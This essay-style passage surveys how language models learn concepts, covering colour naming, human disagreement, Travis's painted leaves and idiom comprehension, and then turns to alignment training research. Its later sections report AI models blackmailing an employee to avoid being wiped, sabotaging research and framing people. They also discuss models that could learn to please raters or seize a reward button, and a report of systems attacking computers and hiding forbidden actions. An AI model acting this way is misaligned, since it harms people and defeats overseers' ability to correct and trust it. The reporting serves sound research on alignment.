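Most of the models matched people closely on typical colours and did much worse on the full set. If the programs' answers match people's on the typical colours, GLM must have got only about two thirds of the others right. However, the standard also changed, from people's answers to the programs'. We don't know how often an individual person's answer would differ from the programs' on a greyish or in-between chip, so part of the drop may come from colours that have no single right name.

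The researchers then showed the models 957 colours, let them answer freely, and repeated each question 100 times. GLM called a wide range of blues simply "blue", while Qwen often said "light blue" or "dark blue". Neither habit is a mistake, since light blue is a blue. Inconsistent naming is a better reason to doubt a model's grasp of colour. Of the colour names Qwen used, 14 were its answer for at least one sample at least half the time, but only two were its answer for any sample all 100 times. For GLM, the counts were 30 and 24.

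The models also named colours differently depending on what was coloured. Gomez-Villa and colleagues rendered shapes such as cubes and spheres, and everyday objects such as mugs and teddy bears, in all 957 colours. Qwen described 55 per cent of the flat squares but 90 per cent of the objects with one of the 21 names that all the models shared. InternVL3 added a word such as "light" or "dark" in about 54 per cent of its answers about sofas and 6.4 per cent of those about cubes.

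This could be a bias from training, since furniture sellers probably describe the colour of a sofa more precisely than anyone describes the colour of a cube. But it is not clearly an error. Light and shadow make a solid object look different from a flat square, "blue" and "light blue" can both be true of the same sofa, and nobody asked people to name the same pictures. The change would show a failure to grasp the concept only if the model called a sofa red and a cube of the same colour something incompatible with red.

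People, too, name colours differently depending on the object. In *Semantic Context Matters*, Yerkin, Kadyrgali and colleagues (2026) sorted the names of cosmetics, Crayola crayons and car paints into 86 colour regions. One dark red region contained "Oxblood" and "Bronze" among the cosmetics, "dark venetian red" among the crayons and "Indiana Red Metallic" among the cars. These names come from catalogues, so they reflect which colours sellers offer and what they call them more than what customers would say.

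Gomez-Villa and colleagues found that the language of the question also affects which colour names models use. The models had 21 names in common when asked in English, but only six when asked in French. A name drops out of this count if even one model never uses it, so a single model with poor French could account for much of the difference. The part of the model that handles language also affects colour naming within English. In four versions of InternVL with identical visual processing, the share of answers that used the common names was 73 per cent in the smallest, 60 per cent in a larger one and 79 per cent in the largest. A strange colour name can therefore come from how the model handles language rather than from its visual processing.

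### How far people agree

In *Not All Color Categories Are Equally Stable*, Toganas, Yerkin and colleagues (2026) asked 92 people at a university in Almaty to name 18 colour samples in Kazakh, Russian or English, using any words they liked. Six samples had been chosen as shades of green, six as shades of red and six as shades of yellow. About 66 per cent of the names given to the green samples were names for green, compared with 46 per cent for red and 39 per cent for yellow.

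People's names for strong colours usually matched the designers' labels. More than 90 per cent of people called the two most saturated reds red. But across all three colours, only 25 per cent of the names for the least saturated samples matched. People called pale reds pink or coral, and one person described a sample as the colour of a tennis ball.

These percentages understate how much people agree. They count only answers that match the designers' label, so if everyone had called one of the yellow samples brown, it would have scored zero despite perfect agreement. Something like this may have happened with a medium yellow that only 4 per cent of people called yellow. The figure for green would also rise from 66 to 83 per cent if it included "lime" and the everyday Russian name for lettuce green. The experiment therefore shows how easily a colour loses its usual name as the shade changes,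 which is slightly different from showing how much people disagree. Its samples and scoring differed from those in the tests of models, so we can't say whether the models do better or worse than people on unusual shades.

People also disagree about concepts other than colours. The linguist William Labov found in 1973 that people draw the line between cups and bowls at different heights and widths, and differ most over unusual shapes. In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (2023), Marti, Wu and colleagues tried to count the versions of a concept that people have. They asked 1,799 people which of two animals, or two American politicians, was more similar to a third, for example whether a whale or a penguin is more like a finch. Each person answered 36 such questions twice, and the two answers matched in 88 per cent of cases, so few of the answers were random.

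A statistical program then put people who answered alike into the same group, and added a new group only when the answers justified one. It found between 5 and 13 groups for each animal and between 9 and 19 for each politician. The chance that two people belonged to the same group was between about 14 and 70 per cent, depending on the animal, and between 13 and 33 per cent for politicians. On most questions, people guessed that about two thirds of others would agree with them, almost regardless of how many did.

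Marti and colleagues conclude that most people we meet do not share our concept even of a common animal, but this depends on what counts as sharing a concept. Two people may disagree about whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin and still call exactly the same birds finches. In a second experiment, people agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers but disagreed about whether they are graceful. They seem to have different opinions about seals rather than to mean different things by "seal". On Burge's account, the patient who thought he had arthritis in his thigh shared his doctor's concept of arthritis, even though their disagreement was much larger.

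Even if the differences go as deep as Marti and colleagues think, they rarely stop people from talking to each other. The philosopher Diego Marconi supposed that speakers know some everyday words, such as "spoon", in practically the same way. *Avoiding Conflict* doubts even this, and argues that speakers can coordinate without agreeing in their concepts. For example, a guest who asks the host for a spoon at dinner will get one, even if the two would classify a ladle differently.

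We should therefore not expect a model to reproduce one standard human concept in every detail. A model is more clearly wrong if it misclassifies things that nearly everyone agrees on, or treats a disputed case as certain.

### Colour learned from text alone

Models trained only on text can still learn how colours relate to one another. *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021) compared representations of colour words in BERT and similar models with CIELAB, a three-dimensional map of colour designed so that similar-looking colours lie close together. The representations partly matched the map, and larger models matched it better. The people who wrote the training text could see colours, and their use of colour words evidently reflects some of what they saw.

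*Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (2023) describes a more direct test. Researchers asked GPT models how similar pairs of colours, sounds and other sensations were. They could reconstruct the colour wheel from the answers about colours. The answers about musical notes produced a spiral in which notes an octave apart lie close together. GPT-4 was also trained on images, so the earlier GPT models' results are better evidence of what models can learn from text alone.

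Knowing how similar colours are to each other may not be enough to tell which one is red. If colours formed a perfect circle, rotating the circle would leave every distance unchanged, so the distances would not show which point was red. *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* (2023) compares GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's similarity judgements about 93 colours with those of 426 people with typical colour vision. It looks for the best match between the human and model patterns of similarity without using the colours' labels. The correspondence it finds suggests that human colour space is irregular enough for a colour's relations to the others to help identify it. But a model that receives colours as numerical codes might calculate the similarities from a standard formula, so the researchers also compared the model's answers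 with two such formulas.

Text helps less with some other associations. In *Advancements and limitations*, a 2024 comparison of language models with people in Japan, the models did comparatively badly at matching colours to emotions and to impressions such as "old fashioned".

The newest models in *Advancements and limitations of LLMs in replicating human color-word associations* matched people's associations more closely than earlier models did, so the gap may have narrowed. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* cites similar difficulties for models rating how strongly an isolated word calls up a sense or a bodily movement, though further training on some human ratings improved their ratings.

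### Painted leaves

In a note beside §70, Wittgenstein imagines someone who says "Show the children a game" and then finds that the children have learned to gamble with dice. The speaker protests that this wasn't the sort of game they meant, and the protest is fair even if they hadn't thought of dice beforehand. Gambling with dice is clearly a game, but the purpose of the request ruled it out, so the misunderstanding didn't come from vagueness about what counts as a game.

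Charles Travis built his general thesis of occasion-sensitivity on cases like this. In his best-known example, a woman called Pia paints the russet leaves of her Japanese maple green. If a photographer wants something green for a picture and Pia says "The leaves are green," she speaks the truth. If she says the same to a botanist who wants green leaves to study their chemistry, her statement is false. The leaves are the same in both conversations, and "green" has not switched to a second dictionary meaning, as "bank" does between rivers and money. Travis concludes that the meaning of a word does not by itself settle what it contributes to the truth of a statement.

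Some philosophers accept the example but think ordinary theories of meaning can explain it. Zoltán Szabó suggested that "green" has two unspoken parameters, one for the kind of thing under comparison and one for the part that has to be green. In the photographer's conversation that part is the surface, and in the botanist's it is the leaf underneath. Daniel Rothschild and Gabriel Segal instead compare colour words to "I" and "here", which have a constant meaning but pick out different people and places in different contexts. On their view, "green" likewise picks out different sets of things.

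Travis can reply to Szabó that the added words need interpreting too. If the paint has begun to flake, whether the leaves are still green on the surface may again depend on who is asking. One could keep adding parameters without end. The reply is weaker against Rothschild and Segal, who do not need a list of parameters. But without one, they say less about how the context determines which things count as green.

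The dispute affects testing. If colour words have only a few hidden parameters, testers could vary each one and test the words fairly thoroughly. If Travis is right that there is no complete list of parameters, a model could pass in every context tested and still go wrong in one the testers had not thought of. Either way, a competent speaker has to give the photographer and the botanist different answers.

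### Red hair, red wine and red cabbage

Red hair is mostly orange or brown, red wine can look nearly black in the bottle, and red cabbage is purple. A comparison class explains much of this, because "red" separates each thing from its usual alternatives, even if its colour would not be called red on a paint card. The word distinguishes red hair from black, brown and blond hair, red wine from white and rosé, and red cabbage from paler cabbages.

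Whether something counts as red can depend on the purpose as well as the comparison class. Red cabbage turns blue when boiled in alkaline water, but the cook has still made red cabbage. A child asked to bring something red for a collage would be wrong to bring the same cabbage. Hair dyed red is red to a hairdresser, but not to a geneticist looking for people with the gene for red hair.

"Red hair", "red wine" and "red cabbage" are also stock phrases. Each will have appeared many times in a language model's training data, so the model could have learned them one by one without learning how the use of "red" depends on what it describes. Travis's leaves are probably in the data too, since philosophers discuss them so often. Correct answers about any of these examples would therefore be weak evidence that the model can handle a new case.

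No published test seems to give language models cases like Travis's. The nearest evidence is the work on phrases such as "fake watch", in which the largest models gave the same answers as people when a short context settled the answer. That is encouraging, but those contexts mostly changed the facts about the object, whereas Travis's cases keep the facts the same and change only the purpose.

Such a test would not be hard to write. Suppose a film crew dyes white wine red for a dinner scene. The director, who is checking the colours on the table, and an actor who gets headaches from red wine both ask whether there is red wine in the glasses. The correct answer is "yes" for the director and "no" for the actor. A model that ignored the purpose of the question would give both the same answer and get half of the questions right, so testers should count a pair as correct only when both answers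 are. They would also need to ask people the same questions, because people may not all share philosophers' intuitions.

### Keeping both readings of an idiom

The meaning of an idiom such as "kick the bucket" doesn't follow from the meanings of its words, so a learner has to memorise it. But the same phrase can also be literal, as in "He kicked the bucket, and milk ran across the barn floor." Here the reader finds out that there is a real bucket only after the phrase is over, and someone who had already dropped the literal reading would have to go back to it. Handling idioms therefore requires knowing the special meaning and using context to decide whether it applies.

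A high score on a test of idioms may be weak evidence of the second skill. Sharara and Abi Akl (2026), in *IdiomX*, collected more than 190,000 example sentences, many written by language models, for over 12,000 idioms, and trained a small network, RoBERTa, to classify each use as idiomatic or literal. It got 92.6 per cent of the test sentences right, but it labelled "He kicked the bucket lightly to move it aside" as idiomatic.

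A much simpler program that weighs only which words occur in a sentence, not their order, got 86.5 per cent right on the same test. Evidently a program can do much of the task just by using the fact that words like "illness" tend to accompany one reading and words like "yard" the other. Some of the labels also look doubtful. For example, one of RoBERTa's most confident "errors" was calling "at first blush" idiomatic in a sentence about a committee's reputation, which seems right.

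Another common clue is the form of the phrase, because people who mean it literally often change the wording. The DICE test removes this clue by using exactly the same wording in its literal and figurative sentences. In *Stands to Reason*, Phelps, Wilkens and colleagues (2025) used DICE and three other datasets to test whether models do better when they reason step by step before answering. They compared ordinary open models with versions trained to reason, scoring them from 0 to 1. Averaged over the four datasets, reasoning raised the score by 0.024 for a model with 14 billion parameters, 0.017 for one with 32 billion and 0.035 for one with 70 billion.

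The reasoning version of a 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.167 lower than the original. But this version had first gone through extensive training in mathematics, which made it much worse at idioms. Training it to reason then raised the score by 0.093. The loss therefore seems to come from the mathematics training, not the reasoning training.

The larger models may have had little room to improve. They could nearly always define the idiom, and some of the answers marked wrong may have been acceptable. Three of the researchers reviewed 15 such answers per model from each of two datasets, and judged between a third and 60 per cent to be acceptable because the items were ambiguous or mislabelled. The samples were small, but they suggest that the published scores are too low.

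### When the context calls for the literal reading

*Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages* (Almheiri, Elbouardi and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger gap. Native speakers of 18 languages and dialects other than English collected 2,278 idioms. A Vietnamese speaker, for instance, may say that a man courting two classmates at once "catches fish with both hands". For each idiom, the native speakers wrote a sentence and revised a short conversation drafted by GPT-5. If the idiom also made sense literally, they did the same for its literal meaning. The model being tested then chose among the correct figurative meaning, the correct literal meaning and a wrong version of each.

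For nine of the languages, native speakers answered a tenth of the questions. The table compares their results on these questions with those of the best commercial model and the best open model overall.

| | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemma 3 (27B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figurative uses | 97% | 95% | 90% |
| Literal uses | 89% | 59% | 59% |
| Single sentences | 92% | 76% | 72% |
| Conversations | 96% | 85% | 84% |

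Gemini nearly matched people when the idiom was used figuratively, but fell 30 points behind them when it was used literally. The contrast was even sharper on the full set of questions in Chinese, Japanese and Russian, where GPT-5.2 chose correctly for 97 per cent of the figurative uses and 35 per cent of the literal ones. A model that ruled out the two wrong options and chose at random between the figurative and literal meanings would have scored 50 per cent on each.

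Overreliance on memorised meanings explains this better than unfamiliarity with the idioms does, since Gemini could pick out the figurative meaning of 95 per cent of them without context. When Almheiri and colleagues asked what a phrase meant without giving any context, Gemini favoured the figurative meaning over the literal one by 79 percentage points. Mixtral, an older model, had almost no preference and scored highest on literal uses, at 64 per cent, though it recognised fewer of the idioms.

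Preferring the figurative meaning is sensible when there is no context, since anyone who asks what "kick the bucket" means probably wants to hear that it means to die. The mistake is keeping this answer after the context has ruled it out. One might expect a machine to make the opposite mistake and take everything literally.

The test may exaggerate the fault somewhat. Each question asks what the phrase means, and a model could take that as asking for the dictionary meaning rather than the meaning in the sentence. The answer options were also written to suit the conversations, so the literal option does not always fit the single sentence, especially in Japanese. But people answered the same questions with the same options, and in Russian they got 98 per cent of the literal uses right, while Gemini got 30 per cent. The wording alone is unlikely to explain a gap of this size, though the figures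 for single languages are based on few questions and newer models may do better.

### Competing routes inside the network

In *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs*, Oh, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for the two readings inside a small version of Llama with about a billion parameters, and checked the main results on three other models. They gave it unfinished sentences such as "He would kick the bucket because he was so". "Old" or "sick" fits the figurative reading, and "angry" or "mad" fits the literal one. For each of 245 idioms, they added up the model's probabilities for 20 words that fitted each reading. They could then disable or replace part of the network and measure which reading became less likely.

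The figurative reading depended on the first few layers. Replacing the activity of one early component with its average over all the idioms lowered the probability of the figurative words by 0.30 and raised that of the literal words by 0.16. The same change had much less effect on plain paraphrases such as "He would die because he was so". These layers seem to retrieve the stored meaning of the phrase while suppressing the literal one.

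The literal reading persists, however. Information from the idiom reaches the end of the sentence by two routes. The route through the next word, "because", carries mainly the figurative reading, while the direct route from the idiom to the final prediction carries mainly the literal one. When Oh and colleagues removed the literal information from the direct route, the probability of the literal words fell by up to 0.25 and that of the figurative words rose by up to 0.20. Removing the figurative information from the same route lowered the probability of the figurative words by only about 0.10.

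An earlier sentence can change how the network reads an idiom. After "The vending machine ate his coins", the first layers still retrieved the figurative meaning of "kick the bucket", but less strongly. Somewhat later layers used the surrounding words to shift the prediction towards the literal reading. This is close to what using an idiom requires, since the network keeps both readings available and the context determines which one it favours.

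The order of these steps could also explain why larger models keep to the figurative meaning. If a network retrieves the stored meaning first and corrects it later, a weak correction will leave the stored meaning in place. But Oh and colleagues studied small models on sentences made from a single template, and in the experiments with context they kept only the cases where the context had moved the probabilities in the right direction. They therefore traced how the network succeeds, and someone would have to trace its failures in the same way to find out whether a weak correction causes them.

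## Teaching models what counts as harmful or honest

Companies that build chatbots want them to refuse harmful requests and answer honestly. They teach models what counts as harmful or honest partly by example, using sample conversations and people's ratings of answers, and then test the models on more conversations. A model with the wrong rule for "harmful" may pass these tests and still hurt someone in a situation the testers never tried, which is a more serious error than misnaming some colours because of a wrong rule for "red".

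### The strawberry and the button

AI safety writers have long worried that a model may learn what the labeller rewards instead of what the labeller means. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Look where I’m pointing, not at my finger*, imagines developers who want an AI system to put a strawberry on a pedestal. To teach the system what a strawberry is, one person places various objects on the pedestal in front of a camera, and another presses a button on seeing a strawberry there. The developers intend each press to indicate the strawberry. But the second person has to see the object, take it for a strawberry and move a finger before the button is pressed, so the examples also fit the rules "whatever this person takes for a strawberry" and "whatever gets the button pressed". A system that learned the first rule might make a convincing plastic strawberry, and one that learned the second might build a small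 robot to press the button.

The rival rules for "red" fitted the five samples as well as the intended rule did, but in Yudkowsky's case a rival can fit better. Suppose the second person mislabels three objects in 1,000, for instance by slipping and hitting the button while a scarf is on the pedestal. The rule "strawberry" then matches 997 labels, but a rule that predicts every button press, including the accidental ones, could match all 1,000. Experiments would not expose the mistake either. If the system tries a plastic strawberry and the person mistakes it for a real one, the button press supports the wrong rule. Yudkowsky suggests that the system could instead ask people, in words, which rule they meant.

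The argument concerns a very capable learner. A paint classifier cannot represent the labeller's state of mind, and most learners would need to add a whole theory of the labeller just to fit three extra labels. A language model would have less to add, because it already learns a great deal about people from their writing. Labellers' mistakes about honesty may also be more regular than chance labelling errors, because people can only reward answers that seem honest to them. A model that says what the rater will believe should earn ratings at least as high as one that says what is true, and higher ones when the rater is wrong about the facts.

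### A fair share of the juice

A learner that doesn't confuse the label with the thing can still go wrong. *Concept Alignment* argues that people and AI systems need to share concepts before they can share values. Young children think a tall, thin glass holds more juice than a short, wide one, even after watching someone pour the same amount into both. So a child and an adult who both want to divide the juice fairly may find it hard to agree on how to do it.

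*Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) analyses this problem mathematically for systems that infer what people value from what they do. In the juice example, an observer who assumes that the child understands volume would see the child choose the tall glass and conclude that the child likes tall glasses, when the child only wants more juice. Rane and colleagues show that ignoring a person's concepts can lead to systematic mistakes about the person's values, and they propose inferring concepts and values together. In their experiments, people took into account which concepts someone was using.

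### The coin at the end of the level

Before chatbots became common, researchers had shown that a reward can teach an unintended goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a program to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The program got a reward only for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the program still avoided obstacles skilfully, but it usually ran past the coin to the end of the level. The end of the level was a distinction in Armstrong's sense, because it picked out the coin's location in every training level.

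In another experiment, a program trained to find a yellow line in a maze had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. This was a mistake only if the designers cared about shape rather than colour, and the training had not distinguished between the two.

Putting the coin in a random place in just 2 per cent of the training levels made the program much more likely to go for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the last fifth of the level was enough for a program to find them anywhere. A program that had to find a piece of cheese in a maze needed more variety. It kept heading for the top right corner until the cheese appeared over quite a large area in training.

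### Blackmail and good advice

In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional scenarios. In one, a model handling an organisation's email learns that an employee called Kyle is having an affair and is about to wipe the model. Some models threatened to reveal the affair unless Kyle called off the wipe.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways to train unethical behaviour out of Anthropic's models. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option an average of 22 per cent of the time across three scenarios, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

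They first trained the model on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant resisted the temptation, but this lowered the rate only to 15 per cent. They then gave the model that wrote the answers extra instructions, such as to be open about its uncertainty and to oppose deception, and removed those instructions before training. The new answers more often discussed the ethics of the situation instead of simply ignoring the temptation. Training on them lowered the rate to about 3 per cent.

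The most efficient training material instead consisted of conversations in which a user faces a dilemma and the AI gives advice. One user, who protects a power grid from hackers, asks whether to let automatic defences affect more of the network without human approval. The AI declines to name a threshold, explains why people who know the grid should make that decision, and suggests first finding out why an earlier automatic response cut off 47,000 customers.

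| Training material | Amount of text | Unethical choices |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, temptation resisted | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, answers with more ethical reasoning | about 29 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice used about a twenty-eighth as many tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes) as the largest set of similar scenarios, and achieved the same result.

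Kutasov and colleagues also report results from separate automated audits, which look for a wider range of misconduct. Training on cases like the test did not reduce misconduct in these audits, and the model trained on advice did best overall. They see the same pattern in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on scenarios like the test. It almost never resorted to blackmail but misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. This comparison is weaker evidence because the two models differ in many other ways.

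Some of the training material consisted of documents and stories rather than conversations. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes the values and behaviour the company wants its models to have. Kutasov and colleagues generated imitation blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts that discussed this document, along with stories about AIs that behave well. Training on a large set of these texts reduced one model's blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. In a related experiment, the benefit persisted after later reinforcement learning aimed at making the model harmless.

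These methods have not solved the problem. Anthropic has used them on every main model since Opus 4.5, yet Lindsey (2026), who works at the company, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey mentions recent cases in which Claude and other systems attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. The two accounts are compatible, because one kind of training can generalise better than another and still not generalise well enough.

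### What reasons might add

Reasons may help because they eliminate more of the rules that fit the examples. A conversation in which a model decides not to blackmail Kyle fits "never blackmail someone who is about to wipe you", "ignore gossip in emails" and "don't coerce people to get your way". If the model also explains that it is wrong to use private information as leverage, whatever the goal, the first two rules don't account for the explanation. The explanation still needs interpreting, as Wittgenstein's teacher found when he told the pupil to write the next number but one, but it applies to many cases that the examples leave out.

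The clearest support comes from *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), which trained two copies of a small Llama model on the same conversations about cheese. In these, the assistant preferred cream cheese to Brie, for example. One copy had already been trained on documents that explained these preferences by a love of affordable things, and the other on documents that explained them by a love of American things. The first copy went on to prefer cheaper art, transport and clothes, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics. Because the conversations were identical, the documents must have caused the difference. Wittgenstein similarly thought that the same ostensive teaching would produce different understandings with different training.

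Li and colleagues then applied the method to scenarios like the one with Kyle. After training on conversations that demonstrated good behaviour and step-by-step reasoning, one Qwen model misbehaved 48 per cent of the time. The rate was 5 per cent when the training also included documents explaining the principles. A newer Qwen model misbehaved 14 per cent of the time without the documents and 7 per cent with them.

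Adding detail can also narrow the rules, as explanations do. Li and colleagues compared three sets of documents based on the same five rules. One set gave only the rules, one added the reasons for them, and one added more detailed rules of about the same length as the reasons. Both additions reduced misbehaviour, but reasons did better at preventing one fault, in which a model twists its safety rules to justify doing harm. In one model, the rate of this fault fell from 20 per cent to 2 per cent with reasons and to 12 per cent with extra rules.

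*Teaching Claude Why* gives less direct evidence for the value of reasons, because the material that worked best differed in several ways. It may have helped by covering more varied situations. Kutasov and colleagues found that variety matters. When they added descriptions of software tools to ordinary safety exercises, the model improved somewhat faster on the blackmail and similar scenarios, even though the exercises never required the tools.

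Claude had rewritten each piece of advice to fit the constitution better. When the researchers kept the users' questions but left out this rewriting, the model took the unethical option 19 per cent of the time instead of about 1 per cent. The situations were the same, so their variety cannot explain the difference, which must come from the answers. But the rewriting may have improved the advice itself as well as the reasons for it, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of giving reasons.

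On the audits, however, training on the larger set of test-like scenarios did not produce the broad improvement that the advice did, even though that set apparently also contained answers with ethical reasoning. Giving reasons therefore seems insufficient when every example presents the same kind of temptation. Variety is a better explanation of the difference, though the advice may simply have resembled the audits more closely. The advice's makers began by describing the behaviour that worried them, an AI taking extreme action to advance its own interests, and asked Claude for relevant principles from the constitution. The advice therefore differed from the blackmail test in form but shared its subject. Similarity does not explain the scores on the blackmail test itself, since training on the scenarios that resembled it most was much less efficient.

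The stories about decent AIs may also work by changing what the model expects an AI character to do, whether or not they explain why the character does it. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in a scenario had a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that a model may treat such a scenario as the opening of a drama and continue it like a science fiction story. They accept that any stories about kind, ethical AIs might be enough.

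Training models to do better on a test can also improve their behaviour outside it. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents devise training methods to reduce ten known faults, including deception and flattery. The agents tried to improve scores on several public tests at once, and their best methods also reduced the faults on a test they had not used and in longer audits. Using several tests may have kept the methods from fitting the quirks of any single one.

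### When examples contradict the reasons

Three people worked on both *Teaching Claude Why* and the cheese experiment, so neither study is an independent check on the other. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested similar methods outside Anthropic. Its models had to choose one of five ships for a trading run. Some models were first trained on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of seven rules, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. All of them were then trained on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. In tests of a large model on cases where the two conflicted, the version trained on the charter documents followed the charter 90 per cent of the time, and the version trained on the profit documents chose profit 92 per cent of the time.

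The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2 per cent, with cases that contradicted the documents. The first version followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time, and the second chose profit 46 per cent of the time. Baines and colleagues conclude that the effect of the documents is brittle. But in the first case, "maximise profit" fits all 8,192 examples and the charter fits only 8,028, so a learner that looks for the rule behind the examples has good reason to drop the charter. As with the randomly placed coins, a few examples that separate two rules had more effect than thousands that did not. Real training data contains mistakes, so a few wrongly rewarded answers could undo a principle that a model has read about at length.

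The model that now mostly chose profit recited and endorsed the charter about as readily as the model that obeyed it, so ordinary conversation would not have revealed the change.

Reasons also did little for rules that the later examples did not demonstrate. When those examples covered only five of the charter's seven rules, the documents raised one model's compliance with the other two from 19 to 53 per cent and another's from 26 to 37 per cent. The gains were smaller when the documents described these two rules without showing anyone following them.

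OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports even weaker effects. Documents about badly behaved AIs made a model behave worse in situations close to those in the documents, but this effect tended to disappear after the model was trained to reason. On more realistic tests, it made little difference whether the model had read about good or bad AIs.

The benefit may have lasted in Anthropic's experiment because later reinforcement learning rewarded the harmless conduct that the documents described. Baines and colleagues used rewards that did not distinguish the charter from profit, and their models mostly came to choose profit. A model with the charter documents sometimes quoted the charter word for word in its written reasoning and then chose the more profitable ship.
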